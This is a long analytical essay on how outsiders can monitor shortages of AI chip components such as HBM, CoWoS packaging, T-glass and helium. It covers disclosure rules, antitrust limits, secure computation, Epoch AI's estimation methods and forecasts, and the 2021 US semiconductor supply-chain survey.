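Observers have fewer places to watch in a concentrated market. When news came that Ras Laffan had stopped, anyone with the production statistics could estimate that about a third of the world's helium supply was gone. In a market with 200 small producers, measuring a loss of that size would have taken months of surveys.

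One company's disclosures can also cover most of a market. Nittobo is listed in Tokyo, so it has to report its results and major investments. In 2019, it told investors that demand for its special glass was growing faster than expected and it would expand capacity by about 70% by autumn 2021. Its latest plans, together with the ministry's subsidy approval, give a date and a size for the next big increase in the world's supply of T-glass. No such document exists for cooling equipment, so an observer would have to add up the plans of dozens of makers.

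These disclosures still need careful reading. The 2019 notice combined T-glass with another product, NE-glass, which reduces signal loss in data-centre equipment. Nittobo's annual report for the year to March 2026 shows an 8% rise in total sales, modest for a company at the centre of a global shortage. Net profit more than tripled, but ordinary profit, which excludes exceptional gains, rose by only 23%. Sales in the electronic-materials business are more informative, and in August 2026 Nittobo forecast that they would grow by 27% that fiscal year.

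### How concentration hinders an observer

When one supplier dominates a market, outsiders have no independent second estimate to check theirs against. An error in the estimate of Nittobo's capacity passes almost entirely into the estimate for the market, whereas errors in a market with 50 producers would partly cancel out. The publications that repeat the 90% figure may all have taken it from Nikkei.

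Companies also keep more secret because each fact is worth more. The news that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026 came from an unnamed executive at a circuit-board manufacturer. Samsung and SK Hynix declined to comment on their helium stocks to Reuters, whose report appeared in Deccan Herald. The estimate of four to six months came from an unnamed employee of one of Samsung's suppliers. SK Hynix had said there was "almost no chance" it would be affected. As far as outsiders can tell, that proved right, but they could not have checked at the time.

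A dominant supplier can fail without any earlier sign in the data, since prices, stocks and delivery times may all look normal the day before a strike or a fire. Before the war, a rise in helium prices would not have predicted an attack on Ras Laffan. Afterwards, spot prices disappeared in part of the market because most Chinese suppliers stopped quoting them in order to serve customers with long-term contracts.

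Prices also depend on one company's strategy. In August 2026 Nittobo said it had largely completed its planned price increases for T-glass and had no further increases planned, although it still could not meet demand. An observer who expected a shortage to push prices up would have wrongly concluded from the flat price that the shortage was easing.

A single large buyer can distort the figures just as much. Suppose customers order 100 units a quarter from a supplier, 40 of them for one company. That company then commits to two years of supply at once. Orders jump to 380 units in that quarter (8 × 40 + 60) and drop to 60 in each of the next seven, although consumption never changes. NVIDIA's switch between two types of packaging was enough to start reports of a fall in demand.

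### Why statisticians withhold totals

A statistical office can promise not to publish any company's figures and still reveal them through a total. Suppose three firms make 60, 35 and 5 units, and the office publishes the total of 100. The firm that makes 35 can subtract its own output and learn that its two rivals make 65 between them. If it assumes that the largest firm makes all 65, its estimate is only 5 units, or about 8%, too high.

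Many statistical offices guard against this with the p-percent rule. They withhold a total if the output left after subtracting the two largest firms is less than p% of the largest firm's output. Here the remainder is 5 and 5/60 is 8.3%, so an office that sets p at 10 would withhold the total. A simpler rule that requires at least three firms would have allowed publication. If the firms made 40, 35 and 25 units instead, the remainder would be 62.5% of the largest firm's output and the office could publish the total.

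T-glass would probably fail the test. If Nittobo made 90 of every 100 units and two rivals made 5 each, either rival could estimate Nittobo's output to within 5.6%. Helium-3, a rare form of helium, is an even clearer case because the United States produces it at only one site, in South Carolina. The US Geological Survey withheld the production figure to protect proprietary data.

If a statistical office publishes a national total and every regional figure except one, readers can find the missing figure by subtraction, so the office must withhold a second region's figure too. Alternatively, it can ask the firms for permission to publish, publish much later, or merge the product with others. A merged category of "special glass" keeps Nittobo's figures confidential but can hide a shortage of T-glass when other types are plentiful.

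These rules do not apply to commercial analysts, because they publish their own estimates rather than data collected under a legal promise of confidentiality. This is one reason firms such as TrendForce can publish quarterly market shares for three DRAM makers.

### The memory cartel and the limits on sharing

The memory makers could in principle solve the problem by exchanging output data themselves, but this would be risky under competition law. Between about 1999 and 2002, several DRAM makers fixed the prices they charged large computer companies. Samsung, Hynix (now SK Hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to fines totaling $729 million. Micron avoided prosecution by cooperating. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine companies €331 million for a cartel that worked mainly through private contacts between pairs of competitors, who shared secret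 information and coordinated their price quotes.

Prompt figures on suppliers' output would help buyers see a shortage coming, but they could also support a cartel. Suppliers who agree to hold back production need to know whether anyone is cheating, and they could use the figures to check their rivals' output. The law has to account for both uses.

American antitrust authorities once published conditions under which they would normally not challenge an exchange of information between competitors. They wrote the conditions for health care, but companies in other industries relied on them too. A third party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five firms, with none contributing more than 25%. Only three companies make HBM, so an exchange among them could not have met the five-firm minimum. The Justice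 Department withdrew the guidance in 2023, which left companies less certain about what they may share.

Buyers sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron over the companies' 2016 and 2017 limits on DRAM supply, relying partly on executives' public remarks. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the companies' similar behaviour was consistent with independent decisions. Lawyers at the three companies still have good reason to discourage any discussion of future output with competitors.

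### What secure computation can and cannot solve

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other or to a central collector. To compute a total, each firm splits its figure into random-looking shares that add up to the true value, ignoring multiples of 1,000. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other firms.

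| Firm | True output | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 412 | 873 | 775 |
| B | 35 | 208 | 691 | 136 |
| C | 5 | 940 | 317 | 748 |
| Sum, ignoring thousands | 100 | 560 | 881 | 659 |

Each firm adds up the shares in its column and announces only the sum. The three sums total 2,100, or 100 once the thousands are dropped. No firm has seen another's output. The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used this kind of method to combine pay data from dozens of local employers.

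But B can still subtract 35 from 100. Secure computation protects the inputs during the calculation, but the answer can still reveal information about them. A total from dozens of employers reveals little about any one of them, while a total from three memory makers reveals a lot, and a total dominated by one glass company is almost the same as that company's figure.

Adding random noise to the total would hide the firms better but destroy most of the information. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical method, scales the noise to the largest contribution a firm could make. If that is 60 units and the total is 100, a common privacy setting requires noise with a standard deviation of about 85. Hiding only changes of up to 6 units in a firm's contribution would reduce this to 8.5, which might still be too much to detect a 10% shortfall.

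A more promising approach is to let the parties learn only whether their combined stocks have fallen below four weeks of use. A competitor would learn little from one such answer, but could gradually narrow down the total from repeated answers at different thresholds. The software also can't detect false figures or differences in how firms count their stock, and lawyers would still have to consider whether the result helps competitors coordinate.

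Secure computation therefore works better for the buyers of a scarce material than for its makers when there are many buyers. Twenty chip companies could add up their helium stocks without learning much about each other, as long as no company held most of the total. They would first have to agree whether to count two months of purchases or two months of gross use.

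## Epoch AI's estimates from public data

Companies that keep their output secret still have to publish accounts, which outsiders can use to estimate it. Epoch AI does this for accelerators in a free dataset launched in May 2026. The dataset estimates the share of the world's leading-edge logic, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that went to NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Each share is the four designers' use divided by the world's supply, and the companies publish neither number.

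### Estimating supply

For logic wafers, Epoch AI starts from TSMC's quarterly revenue by manufacturing process:

wafers worldwide = TSMC's revenue from the process / (price per wafer × TSMC's share of world capacity).

In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometre process. At an assumed $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has 90% of capacity. Customers negotiate wafer prices privately, so Epoch AI allows for prices from $17,000 to $22,000. With that price range alone, the estimate of TSMC's output runs from 364,000 to 471,000 wafers.

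TSMC reports no comparable revenue for CoWoS, so Epoch AI takes analysts' year-end capacity figures and assumes steady growth between them. The midpoints for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 imply that TSMC added about 2,700 wafers of monthly capacity every month. Capacity rises in steps as new production lines open, so a quarterly figure can be wrong even when both year-end figures are right.

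For HBM, one maker's revenue is enough if its market share is known:

world HBM market = the maker's HBM revenue / its market share.

SK Hynix disclosed that HBM made up about 30% of its DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Epoch AI combines such disclosures with Counterpoint Research's estimates of market share to calculate the size of the total HBM market, and the result is sensitive to errors in the share. If a maker earns $2 billion from HBM and its share is estimated at 21%, the market comes to $9.5 billion, but if its true share is 18%, the market is worth $11.1 billion.

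Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025, close to the roughly $18 billion and $35 billion that Micron stated. This match is weak confirmation because Epoch AI adjusted the quarterly figures to be consistent with Micron's totals. Epoch AI has more confidence in the annual figures than in any single quarter.

### Counting chips that companies do not count in public

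NVIDIA reports its revenue from data-centre computing every quarter, but not how many GPUs it sold. To estimate the number, Epoch AI divides the revenue among products using executives' remarks, then divides each product's share by an estimated price. For a Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system, it uses a price of $33,000 to $42,000. The evidence suggested $35,000 to $40,000, and Epoch AI describes its wider range as "somewhat unprincipled".

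NVIDIA reports the H100 and H200 together, although the H200 has 76% more memory, so Epoch AI estimates the mix by fitting an S-shaped curve to six public clues. One clue comes from a January 2026 US export rule that limited H200 sales to China to half of cumulative US sales. Bloomberg reported that China could receive up to a million H200s, which implies a total of about two million. That total is consistent with a Reuters report that NVIDIA had roughly 700,000 H200s in stock, if it had already shipped about 1.3 million.

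A chip sold in January used components from the previous year, so Epoch AI next shifts each sale back in time. It assumes that TSMC finished the logic wafer 10 weeks before the sale and that packaging, which uses the memory, began eight weeks before. If sales are spread evenly over a 13-week quarter, 10/13 (77%) of the logic was finished in the previous quarter. For packaging and memory, the fraction would be 8/13 (62%), which Epoch AI rounds up to two-thirds.

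Epoch AI's publications use different lags for logic. The methodology uses 10 weeks, the FAQ 12 and an analysis of annual shares 16. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since the 10 weeks start when the wafer is completed, months after TSMC begins work on it. Someone estimating how long a new order takes needs the longer figure.

### One accelerator through the formulas

Three formulas convert chips into components:

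logic wafers = chips / (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM cost = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package usually ruins the dies and memory inside it. The calculation below is for 100,000 NVIDIA B300s, each with two logic dies and 288 GB of HBM. NVIDIA publishes the memory capacity, but the other inputs are illustrative: 60 dies per wafer (enough for 30 GPUs), a die yield of 75%, a packaging yield of 90%, 14 packages per wafer and $15 per gigabyte of HBM.

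| Component | Calculation | Needed for 100,000 B300s | Share of world supply, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 100,000 / (30 × 0.75 × 0.9) | 4,900 wafers | 0.8% of 5-nanometre-class wafers |
| CoWoS | 100,000 / (14 × 0.9) | 7,900 wafers | About 4% |
| HBM | 100,000 × 288 × $15 / 0.9 | $480 million | About 4% |

The same order takes up roughly five times as large a share of the world's packaging and memory as of its logic. If NVIDIA sold these GPUs evenly over the first quarter of 2026, applying Epoch AI's lags would put $320 million of the HBM in the last quarter of 2025 and $160 million in the first quarter of 2026.

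### Turning NVIDIA's inventory into chips

Sales figures leave out chips that NVIDIA has paid to make but not yet sold. This matters most for the last quarter in the dataset, because most chips containing that quarter's components were sold in the following quarter. Epoch AI did not yet have NVIDIA's sales for early 2026, so it used the company's inventory instead. NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* reports inventory of $21.4 billion in January 2026, up from $19.8 billion three months earlier.

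Accounts record inventory at production cost, so subtracting the part unrelated to data-centre GPUs and dividing the rest by the cost of making one chip gives a number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. A B300 has 96 GB more memory, which at $15 per gigabyte brings its cost to roughly $7,800. The table uses these costs and assumes that 75% of the inventory is GPU-related, the middle of Epoch AI's range.

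| Category | Value | Further assumptions | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | Half of the GPU-related part is HBM | Memory for 330,000 B300s |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | 70% of unfinished chips have reached packaging; 80% are B300s | 1.2 million GPUs, 840,000 of them with memory |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | Deduct 700,000 unsold H200s at $3,480 each; 75% of the remaining chips are B300s | 640,000 Blackwell GPUs |

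Jensen Huang said that NVIDIA had shipped three million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding China. Unsold stock on this scale is too large to ignore, but NVIDIA discloses only the three dollar values in the table, and the other entries are guesses.

An error in the assumed share of unfinished chips that have reached packaging would distort the estimate for logic far more than the one for HBM. The quarterly dataset uses 70%, while the annual analysis used 50%. With the costs above, and about $800 for a chip that so far consists only of logic dies, changing 70% to 50% raises the number of unfinished chips from 1.2 million to nearly 1.6 million. The number that contain memory falls only from 840,000 to about 790,000, because packaged chips account for most of the money either way.

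Timing is a bigger problem for HBM. Epoch AI assigns all the unfinished chips to the last quarter of 2025, although NVIDIA counted its stock nearly four weeks after the quarter ended. At $15 per gigabyte, the memory in 840,000 unfinished GPUs is worth about $3.4 billion, or 30% of that quarter's world market. If 25% of that memory went into packaging in January, the four designers' share of HBM would be about 89% instead of the published 97%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may overstate the quarter's figures and accepts the error for simplicity.

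Epoch AI also assumes that NVIDIA sells finished and nearly finished chips within about a quarter. NVIDIA said it had secured inventory and capacity to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters", which suggests that it may hold some stock, particularly parts, for longer.

The other designers' figures involve more guesswork. AMD makes many other chips, so Epoch AI assumes that AI accelerators make up between 15% and 70% of AMD's inventory. Google and Amazon rely on partners that hold the unfinished chips, so Epoch AI had to predict their shipments for early 2026. Broadcom, which handles production of Google's TPUs, forecast $10.7 billion in revenue from AI chips and networking. Epoch AI subtracted 40% for networking, attributed 85% of the rest to Google and converted the resulting $5.46 billion into 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000.

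### What the estimates show

According to Epoch AI, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to 83–86% for the rest of the year as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM was 64–68% throughout 2024 and rose to 97% by the end of 2025.

| Component | Four designers, 2024 | Four designers, 2025 | NVIDIA, 2024 | NVIDIA, 2025 |
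|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 7% | 10% | 5% | 7% |
| CoWoS | – | 87% | 53% | 59% |
| HBM, by value | 66% | 90% | 46% | 69% |

NVIDIA's spending on HBM nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, mainly because each B300 contains more than three times as much memory as an 80 GB H100. The world HBM market roughly doubled over the same period.

The choice of supply period could explain most of the gap between the 87% for CoWoS and the figure of over 90% in Epoch AI's annual analysis. The quarterly dataset implies that the four designers used about 560,000 wafers, or 87% of the supply in calendar 2025. For the annual analysis, Epoch AI shifted the supply period back by eight weeks, when TSMC had less capacity, and estimated a supply of 580,000–625,000 wafers. Use of 560,000 wafers would be about 93% of that range's midpoint.

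A high share means different things for CoWoS and HBM. Epoch AI measures CoWoS supply as capacity, so unused production lines lower the four designers' share. It measures HBM supply as sales revenue, which excludes unsold memory, so the designers could account for nearly all HBM sales even during a glut if nobody else was buying.

In early 2025, the designers' share of HBM spending jumped from 64% to about 85% in one quarter. Their spending rose only from about $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion, while other buyers' spending fell from $2.65 billion to $0.94 billion. If other buyers had kept spending at the earlier rate, the designers' share would have reached only 68%. The jump therefore came mostly from the drop in other buyers' spending, which fits with NVIDIA's strong bargaining position when it began negotiating its 2026 memory supply that May.

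### The HBM that went somewhere else

Epoch AI labels as "Other" all supply that it can't trace to the four designers. In the last quarter of 2024, this was 36% of the HBM market. This share could reflect purchases by other chip designers, stocks held by partners or errors in the model.

Stockpiling in China probably accounts for a large part of the $2.65 billion that Epoch AI couldn't trace. The United States announced new restrictions on HBM exports that December, and Chinese companies bought heavily before they took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone sent about seven million HBM stacks to China that month. Epoch AI assumes 16 GB per stack, because Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator has four stacks with 64 GB in total. At $12–15 per gigabyte, the shipment was worth $1.3–1.7 billion, or roughly 50–63% of the untraced amount. With 24 GB stacks, it would have been worth $2.0–2.5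 billion, which at the high end is nearly all of it.

The four designers had 64–68% of the market in every quarter of 2024, so the unexplained share was at least 32% all year and the 36% is not very unusual. The share's fall to 15% once the restrictions applied is stronger evidence of Chinese purchases. These probably made up much of the remainder earlier in 2024 as well, though Epoch AI's data doesn't identify the buyers.

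This remainder can be as useful to someone monitoring supply as the main estimate. It revealed a group of customers who published no accounts that Epoch AI could use, and whose departure made HBM available to others. But in early 2025, an observer would have needed the report of Samsung's shipments as well as the remainder to tell stockpiling from a modelling error.

### How independent are the checks?

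Epoch AI compares its results with analysts' estimates, and most are close.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan, for Broadcom) |
| TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, Q1 2025 | 244,000 | 215,000 (SemiAnalysis) |
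| TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, Q4 2025 | 400,000 | 385,000 (SemiAnalysis) |
| NVIDIA's share of HBM, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| Four designers' share of HBM, 2025 | 90% | 95% (TrendForce) |

The largest gap, for Google, may arise because Broadcom also works for other customers, such as Meta. Epoch AI estimates the four designers' share of HBM at 90% and TrendForce at 95%, so Epoch AI's estimate leaves twice as much for everyone else (10% of the market rather than 5%). A small error in the designers' share therefore produces a proportionally much larger error in the remainder.

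Epoch AI calls these sources independent, which is only partly true. TrendForce and the website SemiWiki supplied the model's CoWoS capacity figures, and Epoch AI also uses both to check the model's results. SemiAnalysis supplied GPU prices as well as the wafer counts. JP Morgan does not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether it used the same capacity figures. Analysts also read one another's work and listen to the same earnings calls.

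Statements by NVIDIA are better evidence. After the export restrictions of April 2025, the company wrote off $1.9 billion of unsold H20s. At the production costs Epoch AI estimates, that is 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range that other reports gave. Huang's count of three million Blackwell GPUs is a harder test of Epoch AI's model, which gave 2.54 million, about 15% too few. The missing 460,000 GPUs, if they were all B200s with 192 GB each, would need $1.3 billion of HBM at $15 per gigabyte, nearly 4% of the 2025 HBM market.

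Huang also said that NVIDIA had sold four million Hopper GPUs outside China, close to the model's estimate of 4.3 million. This is a weaker check because Epoch AI had already used his statement to adjust the model's Hopper prices.

The size of Epoch AI's revisions is another measure of error in its estimates. When it updated its model of Google's TPUs, the estimated number of chips rose by about 5%, but their estimated total computing power rose by 36%, because Google had moved to newer versions faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Newer accelerators usually need more memory too, so an estimate of HBM can be wrong even when the chip count is accurate.

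To express its uncertainty, Epoch AI runs the model 10,000 times, drawing each doubtful input at random from its range, and reports the middle 90% of results. In some runs, the four designers use more than the entire world supply, which is impossible. For 2025 as a whole, this happens in almost no runs for CoWoS and about 5% for HBM. It is much more common for CoWoS in the first quarter of 2025, when the estimated share was 99%. The HBM figure for the last quarter of 2025 is also uncertain because it depends heavily on inventory. These two quarterly figures, the most striking in the dataset, are among its least certain. The ranges also can't account for an error shared by every source.

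### A warning or an explanation?

Epoch AI released the dataset on 8 May 2026, too late to serve as a warning of the shortages it describes. The data show a packaging bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, more than a year before the release, and TSMC had itself warned of a shortfall long before the dataset came out. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* still listed the fourth quarter of 2025 as the latest data, so the estimates did not cover the worst of the memory shortage or the tightening supply of 3-nanometre wafers.

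The method could be faster, and with practice a first estimate of component use might take two or three months. According to its *AI chips* page, Epoch AI updated its sales database on 24 November 2026, and by 4 November it had estimated Google's TPU shipments for the quarter that ended in September. TSMC reports its revenue by process within weeks of a quarter's end, and NVIDIA reports its inventory about a month after its own quarter ends. TrendForce already publishes quarterly, and its HBM report for the third quarter of 2026 was available to subscribers in early August.

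Even if published promptly, the estimates would have had mixed value in 2025. A reader in June could have learned that the four designers' share of HBM had jumped to 85%, several months before memory contract prices rose sharply. But the jump was a poor sign of scarcity at the time, because Chinese buyers had just left the market and HBM customers still had the stronger bargaining position. The rise in ordinary DRAM prices that summer was a clearer warning and was visible without a model.

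Epoch AI's formulas are more useful for planning if the user enters future production and capacity. The results then depend on forecasts, but they show which component would run out first. The documentation suggests applying the formulas to US export policy, which allows H200 sales to China only if they do not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers. Suppose NVIDIA sells China a million H200s, of which about 700,000 were already in stock and so need no new memory. The other 300,000 would need 42.3 million GB of HBM, enough for about 147,000 B300s. Selling the chips in stock would easily meet the policy's condition, but making the rest would probably violate it if HBM were the limiting component.

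### From missing memory to a late cluster

Forecasters want to know how a component shortage affects training. Suppose a developer is building a cluster of 100,000 B300s, and the memory for 10,000 of them is due each month from January to October 2027. Packaging and assembly take eight weeks after the last memory arrives. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes one quarter between a chip's sale and its operation in its main scenario. On those assumptions, the whole cluster would be running by about 26 March 2028.

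If HBM deliveries are 10% short, only 9,000 accelerators can be made each month. By the end of October there is memory for 90,000, and memory for the rest takes about five more weeks. The cluster is complete around 29 April.

That assumes every customer shares the shortage equally. If buyers with firm contracts account for 60% of planned deliveries and receive everything they ordered on schedule, the other customers get 30% of planned deliveries instead of 40%, a cut of a quarter. A developer without a firm contract then gets 7,500 accelerators a month and has to wait until early July.

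| Share of planned memory received | Accelerators a month | Cluster complete |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 26 March 2028 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 29 April 2028 |
| 75% | 7,500 | 5 July 2028 |

A late cluster doesn't delay training by the same amount. The computation available for a training run is

accelerators × operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

At 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, 100,000 accelerators perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. The same run takes 100 days on 90,000 accelerators. Starting on time with the smaller cluster therefore delays completion by 10 days, while waiting for the last 10,000 accelerators delays it by about five weeks. The smaller cluster is better unless the model needs all 100,000 accelerators to run. Faster installation would bring every date forward. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install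 new hardware in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year.

### How compute forecasts treat components

The speed and utilisation used above come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the AI 2027 scenario. Dean expected CoWoS and HBM capacity to double each year, but reduced this to 1.65-fold growth because newer chips are harder to package and supply with memory. Better chip designs added a factor of 1.35, giving combined annual growth of about 2.2-fold, which Dean rounded to 2.25. Dean also assumed that the leading developer's share of the world total would grow 1.5-fold a year, so that its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

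Dean's overall forecast has held up well so far. He predicted that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold about 20 million. A newer chip counts as several H100-equivalents if it does several times the work of an H100. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slightly faster than Dean's figures for annual production.

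Dean's forecast was less accurate for individual components. Dean considered logic wafers very unlikely to limit production before 2028, because accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre output in 2023. But 3-nanometre wafers became scarce in 2026, a pressure hidden by combining the two processes in one figure.

Dean's model also shows why a shortage reduces the world's stock of compute by a smaller percentage than it reduces annual production. If production in 2026 were 10% below the forecast of 25 million H100-equivalents, the total stock at the end of the year would be 37.5 million instead of 40 million, or about 6% lower.

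Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on Dean's work but identifies the main limit further upstream, in the machines that print the finest circuits. It forecasts that annual growth in compute will slow from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, leaving the world with around 370 gigawatts of AI capacity. It calculates that the machines could support 780–870 gigawatts by then, and cites HBM and packaging among the reasons actual production will be much lower. It does not derive a separate ceiling from either, so readers can't see how a worse memory shortage would change the result. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, leaves supply limits out of its model. It projects a cumulative 60-fold increase in video volume over 2026–2030 in its highest-growth scenario, then uses Epoch AI's shares to argue that packaging and memory would constrain such growth first.

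Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* models lead times instead of component shares. It estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning and use. Buying GPUs takes roughly half a year, upgrading a chip factory takes two years, and building a new one takes four to five. Under this rule, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as current trends would suggest. The essay describes the rule as rough. For example, xAI built Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, when one to two years was typical.

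The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more optimistic view, in which chip production is a significant constraint but is unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030 if investment continues. One reason is that big AI companies can take a larger share of the available chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than chip production.

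Until then, a shortage of components mostly affects other customers. If the world's compute were 10% lower than planned, a developer expecting 20% of it could keep the same amount by raising its share to 22.2%. Everyone else would have about 12.5% less than planned.

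## The US chip survey of 2021 and what followed

Epoch AI has to work out stocks and output from what companies publish. A government can ask the companies directly, as the US Department of Commerce did in September 2021. The shortage at the time mostly affected older, cheaper chips for products such as cars and medical devices, but the department asked for the figures a buyer of accelerators or memory would want today.

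### What the department asked

Car makers had been stopping production because of a chip shortage. The Commerce Department had already met with the companies involved, but many refused to share their data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House weighs invoking defense law over chip shortage* (2021). Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, blamed a lack of trust. Suppliers said they could not measure real demand because some customers were allegedly buying two or three times what they needed. Customers complained that suppliers later offered half the quantity they had promised.

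The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) had separate questions for makers and users of chips.

| Subject | Questions for makers | Questions for users |
|---|---|---|
| Lead times | In 2019 and now, for each stage of production | In 2019 and now |
| Stocks | Typical and current days of finished, unfinished and incoming goods | Days in 2019 and now |
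| Orders | Products with the largest backlog; book-to-bill ratio over three years | Purchases in 2019 and 2021; average monthly orders in 2021 |
| Customers and allocation | Top three customers for each product and their share of its sales; method of rationing | Quantity wanted over the next six months, and quantity expected |
| Broken commitments | – | Whether suppliers had withdrawn promised deliveries |

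The six-month question measures how much of each order suppliers will fill, which outsiders rarely learn. For example, a user that wanted 1,000 chips and expected to get 700 was 30% short.

Customer names could have helped officials find duplicate orders. If a car maker said it needed 1,000 chips, and three suppliers each had an order from it for 1,000, then 2,000 of the 3,000 chips on order would be duplicates. The form asked for each big customer's share of sales, not of the backlog, so the answers alone could not have proved duplication, but officials would have known which companies to call.

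Answering the survey was voluntary, and companies had until 8 November to respond. They could file a confidential version for the government and a public version with the confidential information removed. In September, Raimondo warned companies that she might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel answers if they did not cooperate.

### What companies held back

TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said that the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's economy ministry said chipmakers would not give up trade secrets without their customers' consent. An investor petitioned a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from naming customers. South Korea's industry ministry expressed concern about the scope of the US request.

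*South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) cites a source who said memory makers had more to lose from disclosure than contract manufacturers. Many devices use the same memory chip, so information about stocks and prices would help many buyers to bargain. Memory was also in sufficient supply at the time, and a maker with plenty of stock has good reason to hide it. In a shortage the incentive can reverse. In October 2026, for example, SK Hynix told investors that its supply was effectively sold out through 2029.

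The department did not insist on customer names. According to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021), it let companies group their figures into categories such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile". Samsung told Bloomberg that its contracts prevented it from disclosing anything about customers. *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*, by Kim, Kim and Jung, reports that Samsung also left out its stock levels and marked the whole submission confidential, while SK Hynix gave stocks by industry instead of by product. Hyundai and Kia, two large users of chips, reportedly chose not to answer.

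TSMC filed one public form and two confidential documents. The public form omitted customer names, inventories and the main bottlenecks, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). The packaging company ASE left most columns of its public form blank. Officials saw more than the public did, but they could not trace duplicate orders to particular buyers because the figures were grouped by industry.

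### What the results rest on

The U.S. Department of Commerce published *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* on 25 January 2022. It reported that users' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Median demand for the chips that buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher than in 2019. Respondents named wafer production as the main bottleneck and did not expect the shortage to end within six months. The worst shortages were in older logic chips, analog chips and optoelectronic chips such as sensors, and every example the department gave used a process of 40 nanometres or larger.

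The survey drew more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer. In its *Analysis of the EU Chips Act*, the German think tank SNV counted 164 respondents, including 44 semiconductor companies and 55 from industries that use chips. SNV treats the low number of chip companies as a sign that firms share little without trust or an incentive, but 44 could cover a large part of production because a few companies make most of the world's chips. Coverage of chip users is a bigger problem, because there are far more of them and no small group can represent the rest.

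*US Commerce Department report highlights alarming chip inventory levels* (Knight) reports that the stock figure comes from only 25 users. These were not a random sample, since companies short of chips had more reason to reply than companies with ample stock. Even with a random sample of 25, a 95% confidence interval for the true median would run from the 8th-smallest answer to the 18th-smallest.

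The figure is lower still because users were instructed to report on the products that were hardest to acquire. Suppose a company buys 100 kinds of chip and has 40 days of stock for 95 of them and four days for the other five. If it reports only those five, its reported median is four days, although the median across all 100 is 40. The lower number may still be the useful one for a car maker, because a car can't leave the factory with one chip missing. But it would be far too low as an estimate of the total stock industry held.

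The 17% figure has a different weakness, because the department did not explain how it separated demand from orders. If a tenth of the 2021 figure was duplicate orders, real demand would have been only about 5% above its 2019 level.

Raimondo said the survey showed no evidence of hoarding (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*). This is weak reassurance, because hoarders could decline to answer, and those who did answer reported on the chips they were least likely to have in storage. Raimondo also said that in a few instances the department "didn't really get what we needed" and would approach those companies one by one.

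### The case for subsidies

The U.S. Department of Commerce released the findings with an appeal to Congress for $52 billion to support American chip production. Its press release, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, reports that the median stock held by chip users fell from 40 days to under five, but omits some qualifications, including that the figure covers only the chips that were hardest to obtain.

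It also lists high factory utilisation, at or above 90% in most plants, among the survey's findings. The department's longer account takes its utilisation graph from a public report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, so no survey was needed to get those figures.

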